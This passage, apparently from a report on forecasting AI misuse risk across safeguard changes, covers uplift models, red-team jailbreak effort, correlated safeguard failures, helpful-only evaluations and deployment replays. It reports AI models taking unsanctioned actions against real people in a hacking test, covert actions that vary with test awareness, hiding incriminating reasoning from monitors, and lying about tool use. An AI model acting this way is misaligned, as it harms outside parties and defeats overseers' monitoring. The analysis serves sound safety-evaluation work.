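*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete worked example of this approach for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause some large-scale harm. Here, a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

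At the center of the argument is an *uplift model*, which estimates how much risk the assistant adds to what would exist anyway. The annual risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The "willingness to pay", f(t), describes how long people are prepared to spend on an attempt, and the "time-cost curve", p(t), is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer makes the calculation with three versions of the curve:

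- p_none, for a world without the assistant, which gives the baseline risk. (The paper's equation for this case shows the next curve instead, apparently a misprint.)
- p_pre, for the "pre-mitigation" assistant, which answers every request
- p_post, for the assistant with its safeguards

The safeguards enter through time alone:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, so the novice either reaches the same chance of success later or gives up before then. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the baseline risk.

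In an invented example, 100 people make an attempt each year. Of these, 70 spend one month, 20 spend three months and ten spend six. Each month of work with the assistant requires two extra months of evading safeguards, so someone who spends three months makes only one month's progress.

| Time spent | Attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it, no safeguards | Success with it, safeguards on |
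|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 20 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10 | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.7 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.3 successes a year to the baseline of 0.7. Without them it adds 5.7, or 19 times as many. The result is again sensitive to the strength of the safeguards. If evasion takes one extra month for each month of work instead of two, and the chance of success without safeguards rises steadily from zero at two weeks to 10% at three months, the total is 1.8 successes a year. Halving the effort of evasion therefore nearly quadruples the uplift, from 0.3 to 1.1.

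Experts have to estimate most of the other inputs, including the number of attempts, the damage, the willingness to pay and the baseline curve. They also estimate the pre-mitigation curve, using tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure uplift directly, by studying how much more harm people could do with a frontier model than with conventional tools. Such studies would replace some of the experts' guesswork.

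Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also starts from a baseline with little or no AI and relies on experts, who convert benchmark scores into estimates of uplift, but it lets AI increase the number of attacks and the value of their targets as well as the chance of success. In the invented example, if removing the safeguards also doubled the number of attempts, there would be 12.8 successes a year instead of 6.4.

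Clymer and his co-authors call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say some of its assumptions are false. They add that a developer can choose all of them to err on the side of caution, but that too much caution risks "crying wolf". They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but urge care where a safety case depends on the model's details. Judging by the invented figures, any case that reports a small uplift probably does depend on them. The model seems better suited to finding which inputs matter most than to certifying that a risk is below some threshold.

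### Measuring effort, and why bans get a separate test

To estimate E(r), the developer hires a *red team*, people who try to get past the safeguards. Each member works through a set of harmful requests written by experts, and the developer records how long it takes to get useful answers, then plots requests fulfilled against time spent. This curve estimates effort, and the developer can estimate harm only by combining it with the rest of the uplift model.

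If the developer enforced account bans during this measurement, red-team members would spend less time looking for weaknesses in the other safeguards, and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore tells them when they would have been banned, adds a time penalty, and lets them continue. To set the length of the penalty, a different red team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

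For example, if someone needs ten hours to obtain a set of answers and would have been banned three times, and each new account takes 20 hours to get, their score is 70 hours. Sixty of those hours come from the ban test, so an error there matters more than one in the main test. If real users can buy verified accounts in bulk, the second and third bans may add almost no time.

### Moving the effect from testers to users

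*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a red team's measured harm rate can change with the test procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling, even when the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results can vary significantly with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

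Even randomised trials have this problem. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes an HIV trial in which combination therapy raised two-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points. Adjusting the result to represent a wider US population reduced the gain to 10 points. The adjustment again assumes positivity and exchangeability, but for joining the trial rather than for being treated. Analysts can check only the positivity assumption.

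Similarly, the forecast for the agent depends on how closely the planted actions resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the reviewer might miss 5% of them but 10% of the real ones, and the company would forecast 200 harms instead of 109. If they are harder to spot and the reviewer misses 20% of them, the company would forecast 64.

Clymer's hypothetical developer deliberately chooses a red team that is more skilled than the novices it represents, so the safeguards look weaker than they are against novices. This is cautious when deciding whether to release a safeguarded assistant, because it overstates the risk. But using the same estimate to infer the risk without safeguards from data recorded under them understates that risk, because a weaker safeguard would have prevented less harm. Forecasters who reuse a "conservative" estimate of a safeguard's strength should check which decision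 it was conservative for.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually rely on several safeguards at once, and multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if the failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, that rises to 10%, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

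*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out miss the same actions. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

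This matters when a company drops one of its safeguards. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions like those in Yang's test, the two judges together let 52 through, and either judge alone would let 105 through. An analyst who knows only that the second judge misses 10.5% when tested by itself would divide 52 by 0.105 and forecast that 495 would get through without it. The correct k for removing that judge is about 0.49, because the first judge catches most of the same actions. A company adding a second judge would underestimate the misses if it multiplied the two rates, forecasting 11 instead of 52.

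The value of k therefore has to come from a test with the remaining safeguards switched on. Yang's figures come from a fixed set of actions that nobody was adapting to get past the safeguards. An attacker who looked for actions that both the rules and the judge miss could get past both much more often than 1.3% of the time.

### Attackers who adapt, and sudden failure

Real attackers look for such gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get past the safeguards on frontier systems, and that one competition found more than 60,000 ways to do so across 19 systems. It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort required. These findings support measuring safeguards by the hours needed to break them, since a test of whether anyone can break them would nearly always show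 that someone can.

But once somebody publishes a working method, the number of hours can fall quickly for everyone who finds it. Clymer's developer therefore keeps the red team working after release, lets it look for published methods and buy others, and commits to correcting the problem within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold.

The safety case claims that the uplift model gives an upper limit on the risk over the next month or more even in the worst case, where the safeguards suddenly stop working. To support this claim, the researchers simulated attempts that began at random times, then introduced a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards. People already partway through an attempt kept their progress and continued at the faster pace. In the invented example, someone three months into an attempt has made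 one month's progress. If the safeguards fail at that point, the chance of success reaches 10% after two more months, compared with about 5% if the safeguards had held.

Because attempts take time, the risk rises gradually. In the published simulation, it took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. That three-month figure comes from example settings and would differ for a real system. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if the method is easy to find.

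Clymer and colleagues say that the argument does not cover harms that someone could cause within days, and leave those as an open problem. The argument also assumes that the developer can restrict access as a last resort. A developer who has published the model's weights can no longer do this, so the risk would keep rising towards the pre-mitigation level.

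## Testing the system with safeguards removed

A developer can measure the pre-mitigation level directly by running the system with some or all of its safeguards off. A *pre-mitigation evaluation* tests a model before its developers apply safeguards, and a *post-mitigation evaluation* tests it afterwards. Direct testing doesn't require unreviewed cases or any harms in the logs. But the result depends on exactly which safeguards the developer removed, and success in a test is not the same as a rate of harm in the world.

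### Ways to remove safeguards

The simplest test is to switch off the filters that scan requests and answers. The model stays the same, so if harm becomes more common on the same tasks, the filters must have been preventing the additional harm. Refusal training can't be switched off this way because it is part of the model.

To find out what a model would do if it never refused, a developer needs a *helpful-only* model, a version that follows harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safeguards and refuses nothing. It adds that this model should do at least as well as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. If the helpful-only version is worse than the released model at ordinary chemistry, its low score on dangerous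 chemistry may only show that the developer trained it badly.

Bowen and his colleagues acknowledge that the term "pre-mitigation" can be misleading. Developers often train helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no earlier version of the model without safeguards, and somebody has to make one for the test.

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs a harsher test, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further and the developer can't recall them. The developer makes a copy that doesn't refuse, trains it on the dangerous subject with the skill and budget of the most capable people likely to misuse it, and measures what the copy can do. Bowen and colleagues did the first and easier step, removing refusals, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. The resulting helpful-only versions refused far less and kept their accuracy on chemistry questions.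 The researchers did not test how much knowledge further training could add. A developer who spends too little on that training will underestimate the risk.

These tests also measure different risks. No-safeguard risk assumes that the other safeguards stay in place, but a helpful-only model without filters lacks at least two. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests. Refusal training or a filter alone would let 100 through, and the two together would let 50 through because they miss many of the same requests. A company that drops the filter should expect 100 harmful answers. The helpful-only test without filters would suggest 1,000, which is ten times too many if the company is only dropping the filter but about right if it is publishing the weights.

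### Capability and refusal together

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both kinds of evaluation, because the right decision depends on the combination:

| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find no dangerous capability | Probably safe as an online service or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
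| Tests find a dangerous capability | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

For open weights, only the rows matter much, since users can train the refusals away. For an online service, the columns matter too.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer should do more than show either that the model can't do the dangerous thing or that it reliably refuses to, because evaluations should also help people plan for failed safeguards and more capable models. Their case is even stronger for a forecast across a safeguard change. Once somebody removes the refusals, only evidence of inability still applies, and only if the testers drew out everything the model could do.

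The researchers surveyed published reports on models from around 2024 and found that companies rarely gave both pre- and post-mitigation results. OpenAI did so for its model o1. Google reported only post-mitigation tests of Gemini 1.5's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not say how often those versions still refused and gave no post-mitigation results. Meta wrote one sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help attackers with weapons, and did not make clear which version it had tested. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the released versions.

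According to the survey, Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. Such refusals make a pre-mitigation score too low, so a report on a model without safeguards should state how often it refused.

### A small test on chemistry questions

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the approach with about 400 multiple-choice questions about chemistry that could help someone do harm. The questions are worded mildly enough that released models almost never refuse to answer. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they used the released models' scores as a lower limit on the models' knowledge. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

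| | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

All four models are now long out of date, but the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is still useful. GPT-4o complied at least three times as often as o1, although the two had about the same knowledge. On this measure, they would be about equally dangerous without safeguards.

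The test is too small to support conclusions about any one model. If a model complies with five of 39 requests, or 13%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 27%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the work using limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which it calls arbitrary. With an accuracy limit of 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerous. Answering multiple-choice questions also differs greatly from making a weapon.

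### What developers report now

Reporting has improved since that survey, at least in places. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5 had access to the model with normal filters, with filters off, and in a helpful-only or base version. (A base model has had no training to refuse.) Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the UK AI Security Institute's assessment of both the hacking ability and the safeguards of a later model.

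Published figures for GPT-6 Astra cover both its hacking ability and its refusals. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol.

Multiplying the share of challenges a model solved by the share of jailbreaks it complied with gives a crude measure of its danger with safeguards on. Sol scores 6.2% (15% times 41%) and Astra scores 3.2% (38% times 8.5%). By this measure, Astra, the newer model, is about half as dangerous as Sol with safeguards on, but two and a half times as dangerous without them. A forecaster who used only the post-mitigation figures would get the direction of the trend wrong.

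The products are not estimates of risk, because the two tests used different tasks and the calculation assumes that refusals did not lower the hacking scores. People can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies could make the comparison much more useful by running the same tasks with and without each safeguard.

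### The EU's reporting rules

The European Union's AI Act leaves the details of such reporting to a code of practice. The second draft of the code said that a developer's report would compare the risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". Bowen and colleagues quoted this and hoped that the final version would keep it.

Under Measure 7.3 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, developers compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as expecting testers to use methods that match the capabilities of likely misusers, such as fine-tuning, extra tools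 and more computing time.

This probably requires something close to a helpful-only model, because a refusal doesn't reveal what the model can do. But the final text no longer explicitly calls for assessing the risk without safeguards, and a company might fully elicit its model's capabilities while still assuming that its account bans work. Even a careful comparison covers only the cases with all safeguards and with none, so a forecaster can't use it to predict what happens if the company drops one filter.

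Other parts of the Code may help forecasters more. Developers who sign it agree to:

- state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold
- leave a safety margin that takes account of people circumventing or deactivating safeguards
- give enough independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as the helpful-only model "if it exists"

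The last of these does not require anyone to make a helpful-only model, and developers can skip it if their model qualifies as similarly safe to an accepted one. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* still urged governments to make access to model versions with reduced safeguards a standard for outside evaluators.

The full reports go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can also decline to sign the code and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. It gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start to enforce the rules.

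### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from December of that year, describes a much more realistic pre-mitigation evaluation than a set of chemistry questions. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. Its designers followed many standard security practices and left no deliberate way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

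| | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

This is strong evidence about what the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on this network starts at about 74%. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

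The result says much less about how often the released model will cause harm. The institute itself points out that it does not reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other limits:

- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. The test therefore could not show whether the models would have escaped detection.
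- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details. They started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to find a way through.

The test ran without OpenAI's safeguards and without the victim's security team, which is also a safeguard. Forecasting what would happen if OpenAI's protections failed requires a test with those protections off and the defenders at work. In the next version, the institute plans to separate breaking in from moving around inside.

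The test could understate the danger. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Sol came out in July, and by mid-November a model from the same company was solving the range every time. So a finding that a model can't do something even with safeguards removed may be out of date within months, and developers have to repeat the test for each new model.

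### Whether these results exaggerate the risk

A company might object that these tests frighten people about a product nobody can buy, since the public gets the model with its safeguards on. It might add that most users don't want to attack anyone and that real companies have security staff.

The objection is right about the public version. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

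N · b · s · d

where N is the number of serious attempts, b is the chance of getting the model's help despite its safeguards, s is the chance that the model can then carry out the attack on an undefended network, and d is the chance that defenders fail to stop it. (The uplift model treats the same question in terms of time.) Zero Energy provides evidence about s alone.

Suppose N is 200, b is 5%, s is 90% and d is 20%. There would be 1.8 successful attacks a year, even though the model nearly always succeeds in the laboratory. With no safeguards on the model, b is 100% and the number rises to 36, which is 20 times as many because b is 20 times as large. A capability test helps to establish how large the risk is, and a test of the safeguards shows how many times larger it would be without them. The increase would be even greater if attempts also became more common because they were easier.

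Some people, however, already use models with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI still monitors approved security users, but offers them a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses less. Developers' own staff may work with even fewer safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed." A pre-mitigation test may therefore be more realistic for a forecast about use inside a laboratory.

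Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones. On 70 cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight models were four to five months behind closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. If that gap held, a pre-mitigation result for a closed model would forecast what anyone could do with published weights about half a year later. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. The gap is also wider on cyber ranges than on single tasks.

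A helpful-only model may still recognise a test, and the test could then understate its tendency to misbehave. In Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI on o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. This effect matters less for Zero Energy, where the models attacked successfully, as instructed.

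### Withdrawing a safeguard at random

A cyber range measures what an agent can do, but a company that wants to cut back its reviewer needs to know how often its agent causes harm on ordinary work. Some medical trials answer a similar question by randomly assigning some patients who are already on a drug to stop taking it. A company can likewise randomly switch off a safeguard in a contained copy of its system, where payments move no money and messages reach nobody.

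Suppose the company behind the invented agent copies 1,000 sensitive tasks into a simulated payment system and randomly assigns half to the usual review and half to none. The expected number of harms is 9.5 with review and 50 without, a difference of 8.1 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11. Because chance alone decides which tasks go unreviewed, exchangeability and positivity hold by design, even if the reviewer notices odd names that the log leaves out.

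The method also needs far less data than reweighting. About 860 unreviewed sensitive tasks would be enough to estimate their 10% risk to within a fifth of its value. Reweighting the live log took about 82,000 tasks to estimate the overall risk that closely.

With an AI system, unlike with a patient, the company can also run the same task twice, once with the reviewer and once without, so that differences between tasks cancel out. It should still repeat each run several times, because a model may act differently each time it does the same task.

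The simulation has to be realistic enough that the agent treats it as real work. It also leaves out the users, who may change what they ask for once they learn that nobody is checking. A company can look for such changes by withdrawing the safeguard from live use in stages. This reverses one of the EU Code's example safeguards, in which a developer starts with vetted users and gradually widens access as monitoring results come in.

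For the agent, the formula for recorded risk predicts these harms in every 1,000 sensitive tasks:

| Share of sensitive tasks reviewed | Expected harms |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 50% | 55 |
| None | 100 |

The company could first cut review to 70%. If it then saw 60 harms per 1,000 tasks, it would know the forecast had missed something and could restore the reviewer before cutting review to 50%. If it cuts review for everyone at once, it may mistake the effect of a new product or a busy season for the effect of the cut. It can avoid this by removing review from groups of customers in a random order and comparing, in the same week, the groups that have lost review with those that still have it.

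Staging offers little protection against rare, severe harms. After 300 tasks without an incident, the risk could still be as high as 1% per task, and the first incident may be the one the company most needed to prevent.

### Ethical limits

Patients in a withdrawal trial agree to take part, and their doctors can usually restart the drug. But someone who loses money to an AI agent's mistake probably hasn't agreed to anything and may never learn that an experiment was under way. So even where the harms are small and refundable, it is better for the company to withdraw review only for customers who have consented. Randomly withdrawing a safeguard in live use is also hard to justify when nobody seriously doubts that it works and the only question is how much it helps. Where the harms could be more serious, the company should test the system in containment instead.

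Containment can fail, as the UK institute's earlier hacking test with internet access showed. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that, by the institute's count, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs across several models. Of the 19 actions, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the institute acknowledged that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

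The institute could measure what the models could do only with the developers' cyber-misuse classifiers off. Open internet access was a separate choice, and it removed the barrier that protected everyone outside the test. The institute kept internet access off throughout Zero Energy. A tester who removes one safeguard to measure its effect should normally strengthen whatever protects outsiders, even if this makes the test less realistic.

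Helpful-only models carry an added risk if stolen, because the thief would have no refusals to get past. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that making such a model only for a report adds to this risk, but think strict security and limited access can deal with it. That seems reasonable for a large developer that already makes helpful-only versions for its own research. A small company with weaker security might do better to test in a government institute's facilities, or to switch off its filters but keep the model's refusals.

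## Checking a forecast against what happens after the change

A company that relaxes a safeguard will soon see how often harm follows, and can compare that with its forecast. But the comparison proves little if the company can change the forecast, the definition of harm or the dates after seeing the results. It should therefore register the forecast, by filing a dated copy that nobody can edit, before it relaxes the safeguard.

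### Registering and scoring a forecast

The registered copy should state the quantity being forecast, how the company will detect harm, and the start and end dates for counting it. It should also include a simpler forecast for comparison and a rule for scoring both. "Nothing will change" is a good comparison because it takes no effort to produce and is often nearly right.

For the invented agent, the forecast is a risk of 0.63% if the reviewer covers half of the sensitive tasks, and the rival forecast is the old recorded risk of 0.27%. Suppose the company makes the change and then finds 50 harms in 10,000 tasks, or 0.50%. A common scoring rule is the negative log-likelihood:

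score = −[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

p is the forecast and q is the share of tasks that caused harm. Lower scores are better, and a forecast equal to the true rate scores lowest. The company's forecast scores 0.0316 and the rival forecast scores 0.0323. These scores are averages over 10,000 tasks, so the small gap between them means that fifty harms were about 600 times as probable under the company's forecast as under the rival.

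The forecast was still about a quarter too high, and the coverage log may explain why. If the reviewer covered 65% of sensitive tasks instead of the planned 50%, the formula for recorded risk gives 0.50%. In that case, the company estimated the danger correctly but underestimated how many sensitive tasks its reviewer would cover. If it had not logged the coverage, it might have concluded that sensitive tasks were safer than it had thought and cut review further.

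### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a detailed check of this kind at OpenAI. They forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and later counted how often it did. The change was a new model, not a new safeguard. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
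2. Delete everything after the user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the instructions for the automated graders. The share of replies that they flag in each category is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

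The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 and measured the real rates from 7 to 21 days after its release.

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. Afterwards it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but they were finished after the release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

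These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The error was much larger for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, while assuming the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

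The study's best-known figure, 92%, comes from categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of these 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven of the 13. Across all kinds of misbehavior that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

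The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Only four of the 13 cases, those from GPT-5.4, were forecast blind, although the simulation got all four right. The 13 cases also include only rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, and nobody knows in advance which rates those will be. In the other 14 comparisons, where the rates changed less, the figures from Williams and colleagues imply that the simulation was right eight times, which is close to chance.

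The simulation also failed to beat a forecast that nothing would change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast was hard to beat where rates had changed little. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories whose rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with eight of the other 11.

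The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehavior. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have done better than the rival method. The inputs also need checking. The team had registered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the rival method look worse than it was. The researchers found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, even though this made their own method look worse by comparison.

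### Replay errors and changed conversations

A replay can give the wrong rate because it does not reproduce the conditions of real use, or because users talk to the new model about different things. To separate these, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If r(a → b) is the rate when model a answers conversations recorded with model b, then

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate]

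In the first bracket, only the conversations change. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it measures the error from the replay environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the public system, and they say they have since fixed it.

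Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools that keep changing, and running an untested model on the real tools could cause the harm being forecast. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only services.

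OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the model recognises the replay

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, because the prompts come from ordinary users. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2:

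| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how others will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

This is strong evidence that the replay resembled real use far more than the traditional tests did, but weaker evidence that the model was unaware it was being tested, because the last two measures detect only what the model writes down. The Astra system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, so low rates on these measures will be less reassuring for newer models.

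### What the study shows about selection

Prompts chosen because an older model failed on them show whether a new model has the same weaknesses, but they are poor predictors of how often it fails overall. GPT-5.4 failed on none of OpenAI's difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the researchers used a fitted formula to convert that result into a forecast real-world rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The replay forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. Across nine categories, the replay forecast the rate more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

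Changes in what users talked about reduced forecast accuracy less than might be expected, at least between two similar models released a few months apart. Older conversations gave less accurate forecasts. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that outside evaluators can use without a company's private logs, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely linked to agents, which rarely appear in WildChat.

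None of this tested a large safeguard change. Sheahan and Carroll measured both the replayed and the real rates with OpenAI's full set of safeguards running, so their forecasts were of recorded risk. A company could replay old conversations with a filter switched off to see what the filter had been blocking in them, but this would not bring back users who had left or been banned.

The main study also left out business accounts, API traffic, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Some of the riskiest uses may be among the excluded data.

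Even the comparison between models was hard to interpret. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. During this period, OpenAI was also updating the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and making other adjustments. Some of the variation may therefore come from small safeguard changes that nobody was studying.

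OpenAI also says that the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this limit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the small probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous prompts to a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and removing a safeguard can make that assumption false.

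### Scoring a forecast while the safeguard still works

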